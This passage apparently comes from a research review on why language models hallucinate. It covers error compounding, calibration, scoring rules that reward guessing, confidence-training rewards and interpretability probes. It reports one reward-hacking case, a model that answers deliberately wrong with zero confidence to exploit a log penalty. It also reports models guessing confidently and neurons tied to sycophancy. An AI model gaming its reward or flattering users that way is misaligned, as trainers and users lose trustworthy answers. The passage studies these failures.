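The algebra is right, but it doesn't explain e. It also has little to do with short answers like "03-07", which is only a few tokens long, so errors had almost no time to accumulate. For longer answers, *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) identifies three assumptions: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one.

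LeCun himself calls independence "a very strong assumption", and snowballing shows that it is false. But snowballing doesn't make a long answer more likely to be free of errors, because it only affects how many errors follow the first one.

The assumption of equal weight for every token matters more. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, point to a measurement that only about 9 per cent of tokens in ordinary text depend much on distant context. They replace LeCun's formula with

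P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where k is the number of key tokens, such as factual claims, and e_non is close to zero. Suppose all the risk in the 1,000-token example falls on 90 key tokens, each with an error rate of 1.11 per cent. The chance of a correct answer is still 37 per cent, so concentrating the risk makes no difference by itself. But if a text ten times as long has only twice as many key tokens, the chance is 13 per cent instead of nearly zero.

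Arbuzov and colleagues have not fitted their formula to data, and they assume that k grows more slowly than n. That assumption is plausible for a long argument from a few premises, but less so for a biography, in which every sentence may add a new date or name.

Recovery changes the result most. Miranda proposes a model that can leave the right track and return to it. If it leaves with probability 0.001 at each token and returns with probability 0.05, it will be on track about 98 per cent of the time, however long the text. This model suits proofs and programs, where a checker can reject a bad step and the language model can try again. Returning to the right track does not help if a false birthday remains in the text. Some theoretical papers still leave out recovery, including *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), which assumes that later tokens never undo an error.

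*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested how errors accumulate in practice. The researchers gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named words one at a time and asked for the running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50 per cent.

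Accuracy per step also declined, so e was not constant. To find out why, the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of the model's earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the worse the model did at turn 100, even in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier total was wrong.

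Reasoning also allowed models to add up far more numbers in one go. DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six when it had to answer directly, while R1, trained from the same base model, managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176, with at least 80 per cent of totals correct. By LeCun's formula, GPT-5's result implies an error rate of about 0.01 per cent per step. All these models write one token at a time, so doing so does not by itself prevent long, accurate work. But running totals are much easier to get right than obscure facts.

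### Models that don't write from left to right

If writing from left to right were a main cause of hallucination, models that write in another order should hallucinate less. Diffusion language models offer a test. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that they start with a sequence of blanks and fill it in over repeated passes, so a word near the end can appear before one near the beginning.

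*Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) compared two diffusion models with conventional ones, using base models and no random sampling. LLaDA was paired with Llama 3 8B, which has a similar architecture and size. Dream was paired with Qwen2.5 7B because its training started from Qwen's weights, so the two should store much the same facts.

| Model | Way of writing | Answers that were wrong | Invented subjects treated as real |
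|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Left to right | 85.9% | 73.4% |
| LLaDA 8B | Diffusion | 95.1% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Left to right | 89.1% | 94.1% |
| Dream 7B | Diffusion | 92.5% | 98.5% |

Both diffusion models did worse. Guo and Tan say this is partly because these models can't change a word once they have filled it in, so early mistakes still shape what follows. Diffusion also produced its own errors. For example, a model might place a number or a programming term far ahead in the text, then drift into a mathematics problem that leads to it.

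The comparison is imperfect because turning Qwen into Dream required further training, which may have damaged some of Qwen's knowledge, and because neither diffusion model had been trained to fill blocks as long as those in the test. More passes improved Dream's long answers but didn't help LLaDA, which mostly filled its blanks from left to right anyway.

Results for models that describe images are mixed. In *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026), 11.7 per cent of the objects mentioned by a diffusion model called Dream-VL were absent from the picture, the lowest rate of any model tested. Another diffusion model, Dimple, had a rate of 19.6 per cent when it wrote in its usual way and 16.2 per cent when it used the same weights to write in the style of a left-to-right model.

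## Calibration and rewards for guessing

A model can avoid giving a false birthday by answering "I don't know", regardless of the order in which it generates text. To do this when it should, it needs an accurate estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct, and training or instructions that make it abstain when that likelihood is low.

### Calibrated forecasts and calibrated text

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which she forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability she gives. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if about 80 per cent of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80 per cent are right. A forecaster can be calibrated without being skilled. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster who says "30 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts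 don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

The theorem about rare facts implies that a well-calibrated base model must generate some falsehoods. This seems paradoxical, because a chatbot needs calibrated confidence to abstain when it should.

"Calibrated" can describe a forecaster's probability estimates or the mix of her announcements. Suppose a forecaster whose estimates are calibrated has to announce "rain" or "dry" instead of giving percentages. On days when she estimates a 30 per cent chance of rain, she picks at random, with a 30 per cent chance of announcing "rain". Over the years, she announces rain as often as it rains, but 42 per cent of her announcements on those days are wrong (0.3 × 0.7 for a false "rain", plus 0.7 × 0.3 for a false "dry"). A base model works like this, because it samples its statements and pretraining pushes their mix towards the mix in the training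 text. If the forecaster instead announces "I can't tell" on those days, her announcements no longer match how often it rains, but none of them are false, and her estimate of 30 per cent is as good as before.

The theorem's measure of miscalibration, δ, is based on what a model outputs, so an assistant that abstains has a large δ. Kalai and colleagues accept that a model that doesn't hallucinate should be poorly calibrated in this sense. Its confidence in each answer can still be accurate. For example, a model that doesn't know Kalai's birthday should give "03-07" a probability of about 1 in 365, which is a good reason to abstain.

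Deciding when to abstain can be easier than answering correctly. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a small model that has learned no Māori. It can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, whereas a model that has learned some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

Post-training can damage calibration. In OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the base model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right, but the match became noticeably worse after reinforcement learning. Newer models have also been poorly calibrated when asked to state their confidence as a number. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, every reported model was less than 30 per cent accurate in mid-2025, and most had calibration errors above 70 per cent. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the first uses the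 model's internal probabilities and the second uses the confidence that models state in their answers.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude named an investment fund. All three were wrong, and none of the chatbots abstained or asked for context.

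Most tests give language models no reason to say "I don't know." If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, guessing a birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being right earns 0.003 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such scoring, whatever the model's beliefs about the answer, because at least one answer must have some chance of earning the point.

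"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten influential evaluations and finds only one, WildBench, that might give any credit for "I don't know". Even WildBench may favour guessing. Its ten-point scale gives 5 or 6 to a fair response with factual errors or hallucinations, but 3 or 4 to one that doesn't help the user solve the problem. "I don't know" would probably fall in the lower band. SWE-bench, a widely used programming test, gives a faulty repair and an admission of uncertainty the same score.

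Benchmark scores influence hallucination indirectly, because developers use them to choose data, designs and training methods. Training can also reward guessing directly. According to *RL-ARC* (2026), a paper on training models to report their confidence, the standard reward for teaching models to reason depends only on whether the final answer is correct. A model trained this way can gain by guessing, with no penalty if the guess is wrong.

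### How large a penalty makes abstaining worthwhile

Many school examinations discourage guessing by subtracting points for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model whose answer has probability p of being correct can expect

p − (1 − p)·L

points from answering. To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence threshold t, the examiner sets

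L = t/(1 − t)

The expected score is then positive exactly when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. A threshold of 0.75 gives a penalty of 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 preprint misprints this penalty as 2.)

| Chance that the answer is right | No penalty | L = 1 (t = 0.5) | L = 3 (t = 0.75) | L = 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
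| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The examiner could instead give t points for abstaining, 1 point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. This leads to the same choice between answering and abstaining.

The right threshold depends on how much harm an error would do. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift. They therefore propose "open rubrics", in which the question states how the examiner will score errors and abstentions. A model can then guess only when guessing is harmless. They acknowledge as a weakness that ordinary users rarely state a threshold, so a chatbot has to judge the stakes for itself.

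### The SimpleQA experiment

Kalai and colleagues tested these incentives on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions using the consistency check, in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The table gives results without and with the check. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the rounded scores in the paper, so they may be off by a point.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Score when told there is no penalty | Score when told the penalty is 1 |
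|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first two columns come from questions that didn't mention scoring. The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who wanted a high accuracy score would leave it out. With a penalty of 1, the check improved every score.

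The penalty reversed the incentive even when the prompt did not mention scoring. At a penalty of 1, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the scoring rule also let the models adjust. Without the check, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the prompt included the penalty. Claude Opus 4.5 adjusted in the other direction. It declined to answer about a third of the questions by default, but its accuracy rose from 37 to 46 per cent when it was told that only correct answers counted.

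The gains in the no-penalty column are less persuasive. Abstaining is pointless under that rule, so the researchers changed the check to pick the better of the two answers. These gains show that comparing answers can improve accuracy, but not that abstaining can.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though they were given the scoring rule. A program that always output "I don't know" would have beaten them. At a penalty of 3, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 75 per cent, but fewer than 75 per cent of each model's answers were right. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they were still too confident.

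### One model with two error rates

Equally opaque models can hallucinate at very different rates, which would be surprising if opacity were what made them hallucinate. In OpenAI's own test of two of its smaller models on SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 24 per cent of the questions correctly and 75 per cent incorrectly. The newer GPT-5-mini answered 22 per cent correctly but only 26 per cent incorrectly, because it abstained on about half of the questions.

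Kalai and colleagues ran both models again, first with the questions alone and then with a statement that only correct answers would earn credit.

| Model | Prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Only correct answers count | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Only correct answers count | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

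The two models probably differ in many ways besides how readily they abstain, so comparing them can't isolate a cause. Comparing GPT-5-mini with itself under two prompts is much better. Its weights were the same and equally opaque under both, but its share of wrong answers rose from 20.8 per cent under one to 76.7 per cent under the other. This is a very clean result on the second causal test, in which hallucination varies while opacity stays constant.

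By default, the model mostly withheld answers that would have been wrong. Under the second prompt, its correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9. About 9 per cent of the extra answers were therefore right, compared with 43 per cent of the answers it gave by default.

Switching from the second prompt back to the first removes 73 per cent of GPT-5-mini's errors but also 27 per cent of its correct answers. Guessing is therefore close to a root cause of the errors on these questions, but it doesn't explain why the model lacked so many of the answers, which depends on what it had learned and could recall.

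### How current models compare

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining doesn't lower the score. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that when the benchmark launched in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first because it hallucinated relatively little, and GPT-5.1 came second mainly because it was more accurate.

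Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version of the benchmark, has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest main score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. No OpenAI model is in the top three for accuracy or hallucination rate either.

The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. It is not the share of all answers that are false, but

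wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

The formula for the hallucination rate leaves out correct answers. Suppose one model gets 60 questions out of 100 right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 20. Another gets 20 right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 60. Both have given 20 false answers, but the first has a hallucination rate of 50 per cent and the second 25 per cent. The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining when it fails to give the right answer, so it is a poor guide to how many false answers a user will encounter.

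Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 per cent, and Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 11 per cent. Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model, answering 68 per cent of all questions correctly, but its published scores imply a hallucination rate of about 69 per cent. It answered about 22 per cent of all questions incorrectly, compared with about 5 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon, which answered only about 59 per cent correctly. Both models are very large neural networks that nobody can read in full, so opacity is unlikely to explain why Fable 5.1 gives more than four times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon.

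Newer models don't always abstain more. On the original questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate rose from 63.6 per cent for Fable 5 to 72.6 per cent for its successor, Fable 5.1, while accuracy rose from 65.4 to 67.2 per cent. These figures imply that wrong answers rose from about 22 to 24 per cent of all questions, about the same increase as for correct answers. Anthropic reports a similar change in another of its models, Mythos 5.1, which abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gives more correct and more incorrect answers.

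Kalai and colleagues doubt that specialised hallucination tests can do much while the main leaderboards reward guessing. At least one leaderboard has partly changed its scoring. In its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10 per cent in its general index, and gives 5 per cent to one minus the hallucination rate. If a model gets 60 per cent of the questions right and 10 per cent wrong, one more guess raises the combined score on average only if it is more than about 65 per cent likely to be right, whereas any guess with a chance of being right would raise the average score if only accuracy counted.

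### Training models to report their confidence

Developers can also change the reward during training. In the method that Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call RLCR, the model writes an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, which dates from 1950. Suppose an answer has a 30 per cent chance of being right. If the model reports q = 0.3, it receives 0.51 when right and −0.09 when wrong, or 0.09 on average. If it reports q = 1, it averages −0.4, and if it reports q = 0, it always receives 0. Honest reporting is therefore best. In general, a model that honestly reports a probability p of being right averages p², so the reward also rises as the model gets more answers right.

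A logarithmic penalty also favours honest confidence, but it has no upper limit, which creates a loophole, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. With a 30 per cent chance of being right, an honest model would receive an average reward of about −0.31. It would receive 0 if it instead gave an answer that was certain to be wrong and reported zero confidence. With natural logarithms, the deliberately wrong answer earns a higher average reward whenever the chance of being right is below about 65 per cent.

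Damani and colleagues saw this happen in a toy task. With the logarithmic penalty, the model soon gave an invalid answer with zero confidence to nearly every problem. Its calibration was almost perfect and its accuracy was zero, which illustrates Kalai and colleagues' warning that a model can have no calibration error and still give a wrong answer every time. With the Brier penalty, the model was right 34.4 per cent of the time, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 2 percentage points on average.

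RLCR trains a model to give a confidence score that software can compare with a threshold. It doesn't teach the model to abstain, because the expected reward for answering, p², is never lower than the zero reward for not answering. Applying a threshold can withhold correct answers along with wrong ones. If a calibrated model has 60 per cent confidence in each of 100 answers, a threshold of 75 per cent withholds all of them, about 60 right and 40 wrong. Training a model directly to answer "I don't know" also loses correct answers, as the relabelling experiment by Gekhman and colleagues showed.

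Later work tries to make the model's confidence more informative, so that fewer correct answers fall below the threshold. *RL-ARC* also uses the Brier score, but draws on the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning as well as in its final answer. It aims to improve calibration without "substantially sacrificing accuracy", which suggests some loss of accuracy may be hard to avoid.

All of these methods need only the model's output and an answer key, so developers can use them without understanding the network. This counts against the repair reading of the opacity argument, at least for errors of this kind. However, confidence learned on questions with known answers may not carry over to questions without them.

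### Misread sources

Incentives explain faithfulness errors much less convincingly. When Westlaw's research tool attributed a defendant's announcement to a court, the passage it cited contained the right information, so the tool did not need to guess. Right-or-wrong scoring would have marked that answer wrong, so it already favours models that read correctly. The misreading must have had another cause, perhaps misplaced attention or associations stored in the weights.

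Scoring could still affect whether users see a misreading if the model is less confident when it misreads. Sometimes the model is no less confident, and neither a penalty nor a confidence threshold would remove high-certainty errors like those that Simhi and colleagues found. The consistency check also fails when a model misreads a passage the same way twice. It should work better on intermittent errors, like those in the flip-flop task.

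Another option is to penalise the misreading itself. Artificial Analysis runs a test of legal work in which graders compare each document with its sources. A document with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. A model can't do well on this test by abstaining, because it has to produce the document, but it can improve its score by checking its draft against the sources.

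## What interpretability has found inside models that hallucinate

Developers can train a model to abstain by grading its answers without knowing what the training changes inside the network. Interpretability researchers have found some of the signals that determine whether a model answers a question or declines to, and have tried to reduce hallucination by changing them.

### Features and steering

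Since most individual neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things, researchers train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to describe a model's activations as a sum of features:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Here x is the list of activations at one point in the model, and b is a constant. Each d is a fixed list of numbers that represents one feature, and each a measures how active that feature is on the current input. Training penalises active features, so almost all of the a's are zero for any given input. Researchers then name each feature by interpreting what the passages that activate it most strongly have in common, so the name can be wrong.

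Steering follows from the same formula. Adding a multiple of d to the activations strengthens the feature, and subtracting a multiple weakens it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used steering to check whether a model gets from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas. When they weakened the features for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the Texas features had helped produce the original answer.

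The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a "replacement model" in which 30 million features replace Haiku's neurons, then traced which features activated which others on a particular prompt. Because the replacement is an imperfect copy, they tested their findings by steering Haiku itself.

### The "can't answer" circuit

With the same weights, Haiku can hallucinate or abstain about the same person, depending on the format of the prompt. Given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with pickleball. Haiku had no information about Batkin, but sentences that begin this way usually name a sport, so pretraining rewards this kind of guess. When the prompt was instead a question about him in a conversation with an assistant, Haiku's reply contained an apology and a statement that it could not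 find a record of a sports figure with that name.

Lindsey and colleagues traced the apology through these steps:

1. Features for sports activate features that favour naming a sport.
2. Features that respond to any conversation with an assistant activate a group that the researchers labelled "can't answer". Declining is therefore the default.
3. The tokens of "Michael Batkin" activate "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group.
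4. The "can't answer" group outweighs the sports features, and the response begins with "I apologize".

When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activate other groups of features, labelled "known answer" and "known entity". These suppress the "can't answer" group, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

If this account is right, artificially activating the "known answer" and "known entity" features should make Haiku answer the question about Batkin. It did, and Haiku named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. Weakening the "known answer" features on the question about Jordan sometimes made Haiku answer with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

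The circuit can also fail without any steering. When the researchers asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, one of the researchers who traced the circuit.

| Question | "Known answer" features | "Can't answer" features | Response |
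|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan's sport | Active | Weak or inactive | Basketball |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Inactive | Active | Declines |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Weakly active | Partly suppressed | Names someone else's paper |

Haiku's features for familiar names responded to Karpathy's name and partly suppressed the model's default of declining to answer. When the researchers weakened those features enough, Haiku declined. Haiku thus erred because recognizing a name doesn't reliably mean knowing the fact in question. The same mechanism might explain why DeepSeek-V3 produced dates for Kalai, whose papers are better known than his birthday, but this is a guess, since DeepSeek-V3 is a different model.

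The circuit explains why Haiku answered, but not why it gave the wrong title. Karpathy's papers are not obscure, so Haiku may have failed to recall a fact it had stored. It is also unclear how much the "known answer" features show about what Haiku knows. Lindsey and colleagues allow that the network may only be making a plausible guess based on how familiar a name is.

Some steering experiments gave unexpected results. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and the researchers had to push features far beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

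Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations cover only a small fraction of what the model computes. The replacement model also copies Haiku's attention without explaining it, so a trace can't show why the network drew on one passage and not another. This is a serious gap in studying faithfulness errors, because some of them may come from misplaced attention.

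### The same signal in open models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a subject as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest. They looked for features that, across all four types of subject, were active on known subjects and inactive on unknown ones, or the reverse.

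In the smallest Gemma 2 model, one feature responded to the film *12 Angry Men* and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Another responded to the invented titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", and to the misspelt name "Michael Joordan".

The researchers steered the model while it answered sets of 100 questions about unknown subjects. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made it decline almost all of them, while strengthening the "known" feature made it decline only slightly fewer than usual. In one of those latter cases, it invented a birth date, 1 August 1994, for a made-up player called Wilson Brown. When the researchers edited the weights so that no layer could produce the "unknown" feature, the model declined far less often. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

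Strengthening the "unknown" feature also made Gemma decline to say where LeBron James, one of the world's most famous basketball players, was born. The intervention was crude, because the numbers the researchers added were about twice as large overall as the activations they were changing.

The "unknown" feature triggers refusals and may also interfere with recall. Later layers normally use attention to retrieve facts from the position of the subject's name, and strengthening the feature reduced that attention, even for known subjects.

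Ferrando and colleagues found these features with autoencoders trained on the base model, but the features also affected the assistant's refusals. Post-training seems to have connected a signal already present in the base model to a new behaviour. This fits the evidence that fine-tuning can change whether a model guesses or abstains without filling the gaps in its knowledge.

### Neurons that predict hallucination

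Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for individual neurons that predict false answers. They asked each model trivia questions ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For every neuron j in a layer, they then measured

contribution = ‖hⱼ‖ / ‖h‖

where h is the layer's output, hⱼ is the part of it that comes from neuron j, and the bars denote the length of each list of numbers treated as a vector. They averaged this over the tokens of the answer itself, leaving out filler such as "The answer is". They cite *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) for the point that factual errors tend to appear in specific names and key terms.

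The probe gave each neuron a weight, and a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values pushed most of them to zero. The neurons left with positive weights, called "H-neurons", made up between 0.001 and 0.035 per cent of the neurons in the six models tested.

In Gemma 3 27B, the probe correctly classified 83.6 per cent of answers to trivia questions, 72.0 per cent of answers to biomedical questions, and 95.9 per cent of answers to questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine. Probes that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons scored 65.2, 61.8 and 58.2 per cent. But in Llama 3.1 8B, the H-neurons did worse than random ones on the questions about nonexistent things, at 43.1 against 50.6 per cent.

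Gao and colleagues then multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, the models generally became more likely to accept a false premise, such as that cats have feathers, and to repeat false information from the prompt. They also became more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and to help with harmful requests. Some models, however, complied less at certain settings. The researchers conclude that these neurons encode a general tendency to give people what they ask for, even at the expense of the truth.

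The H-neurons seem to originate in pretraining. Probes trained on the assistants also worked on the corresponding base models, scoring above 86 per cent on trivia for the Mistral models. In most of the models, post-training changed these neurons less than others. Gao and colleagues blame next-word prediction, which rewards a fluent continuation whether or not it is true. That explanation must be incomplete, since post-training greatly affects how often a model guesses. It may do so mainly through other parts of the network.

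The neurons selected in these results may not be the only ones that predict false answers. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in two 4-billion-parameter Gemma models and also predicted false answers from very few neurons, in one case 9 out of 348,160. But across three sets of questions, 19 of the 22 neurons examined in one model were closely correlated with neurons that the probe had left out. If two neurons always fire together, the penalty doesn't favor either one, so which one the probe keeps is arbitrary. When the probe was fitted again on resampled data, it often selected different neurons, and no neuron was selected for all three sets of questions.

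Suppressing the neurons did not make the model more accurate either. Switching off the nine neurons reduced accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent, while switching off random neurons in the same layers reduced it to 48.2 per cent. Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, so the drop may reflect more refusals. They also did not check whether switching off the neurons damaged the model's other abilities. Gao and colleagues say that suppressing or amplifying the neurons isn't enough to control hallucination.

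### Recall and truth

A probe that separates right answers from wrong ones doesn't necessarily detect falsehood. Gao and colleagues compared questions a model always gets right with ones it always gets wrong, so their probe could succeed just by detecting whether the model has recalled anything about the subject.

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that activations mostly reveal whether a model is drawing on associations with the subject. For example, a model might complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland" because it has no information about her. It could also say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because his name appears so often near that city's. Both statements are false, but the second draws on a strong association with the subject, as a correct answer would.

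The researchers gave Llama 3 8B 12,293 unfinished factual sentences. They blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. They classed a false answer as an *associated* hallucination if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as *unassociated* otherwise. Llama produced 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

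They scored methods of detecting hallucinations by AUROC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Existing methods scored 0.86 to 0.93 on unassociated hallucinations but only 0.48 to 0.69 on associated ones.

Associated hallucinations, which are hard to detect, are more common on popular subjects. They made up 1 per cent of answers about the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views and 14 per cent of answers about those with the most. Unassociated hallucinations fell from 94 to 34 per cent, so about three in ten errors on the most viewed subjects were associated. Haiku's answer about Karpathy looks like an associated hallucination.

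The detection scores are poor partly because of how Cheang and colleagues defined the groups. They classed false answers as associated if they depended on the subject's name in a similar way to correct answers, so some resemblance elsewhere was likely. They also found a resemblance in measurements they had not used to sort the answers. In the early layers, for example, the activations for the subject's name were about as strong for associated hallucinations as for correct answers, and weaker for unassociated hallucinations.

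Activations probably contain information about more than recall. For example, Gekhman and colleagues' probe ranked the correct answer, "Volvo Buses", above "BMW", the false answer that Gemma 2 strongly favoured. But the probe scored answers supplied to it, which may be easier than flagging a false answer without a true one to compare it with.

In *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) followed false associations from layer to layer in models of up to about a billion parameters by decoding each layer's activations into the words they most resembled. In one prompt, the word "river" showed that "bank" meant a riverbank. The decoded words were about rivers in earlier layers but about finance in later ones, and the model chose the financial meaning. One would expect this pattern if a more common association had overridden the clue.

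### Whether probes transfer

A probe would be most useful if developers could train it on convenient trivia questions and then rely on it for other kinds of questions. Cavus and colleagues tested whether this works in Gemma 3 4B, using general trivia, biomedical questions and questions that people typed into a search engine.

| Probe trained on | AUROC on trivia | AUROC on biomedical questions | AUROC on search questions |
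|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Biomedical questions | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Search questions | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

The trivia probe transferred well and did better on biomedical questions than on new trivia questions. The biomedical probe was almost perfect on its own subject but not much better than chance on the other two. So a probe's score on one set of questions doesn't reliably predict its score on another.

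Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained H-neuron probes on a wider range of fields: trivia, legal cases, financial news, school science, moral judgements and computer code. They used five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.783 when the training and test questions came from the same field, and 0.563 when they came from different fields. They conclude that hallucination has no single signature in the network.

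That conclusion may be too strong, because Vaddi and Vaddi counted every wrong answer as a hallucination. A model that misjudges whether a financial news item is positive, or whether a program has a security flaw, makes a mistake without inventing a fact. Their results do show that a probe for errors in one kind of task can be nearly useless in another. Cavus and colleagues' results suggest that transfer is better, though still uneven, when all the tasks involve recalling facts.

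### Web agents that invent page elements

A web agent is a language model that operates websites by choosing what to click or type. It sometimes chooses something that isn't on the page. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) examines this fault in Qwen2.5-7B on live websites. At each step, the model received a list of the available actions and an instruction to choose from it. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6 per cent were not on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla on the website of the car dealer CarMax, the model tried to type into a nonexistent search box instead of clicking an available link labelled "Shop".

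These are faithfulness errors, since the correct options were in the prompt. A probe predicted them with an AUROC of 0.80 before the model had generated any of its response. The researchers decoded the later layers and found that the later layers had converged on generic words such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore", which describe a plan that would be sensible on a different page.

Steering along the direction the probe found corrected 85 per cent of the invented actions but turned 7 per cent of the valid ones into invented ones. If those rates held for all 2,071 actions, the share of invented ones would fall from 32.6 to about 10 per cent, and steering would have introduced nearly half of those. An action counted as corrected if it appeared on the list, so it could still be the wrong thing to click.

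The steering lost much of its effect when Aghzal and colleagues presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a data format for programs. The probe had evidently learned something about the format as well as about the error.

They also failed to find a compact mechanism behind the errors. Of their many attempts to adjust particular layers and attention heads, the best corrected only 8.9 per cent of the invented actions and spoiled 2.4 per cent of the valid ones. The list of actions clearly influenced the model's choice, but the researchers couldn't identify which part of it led to a given error. Features from an existing autoencoder, trained on ordinary text, had no obvious connection with the errors. People can therefore predict and partly correct an error without understanding how the network produces it.

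### From reading to repair

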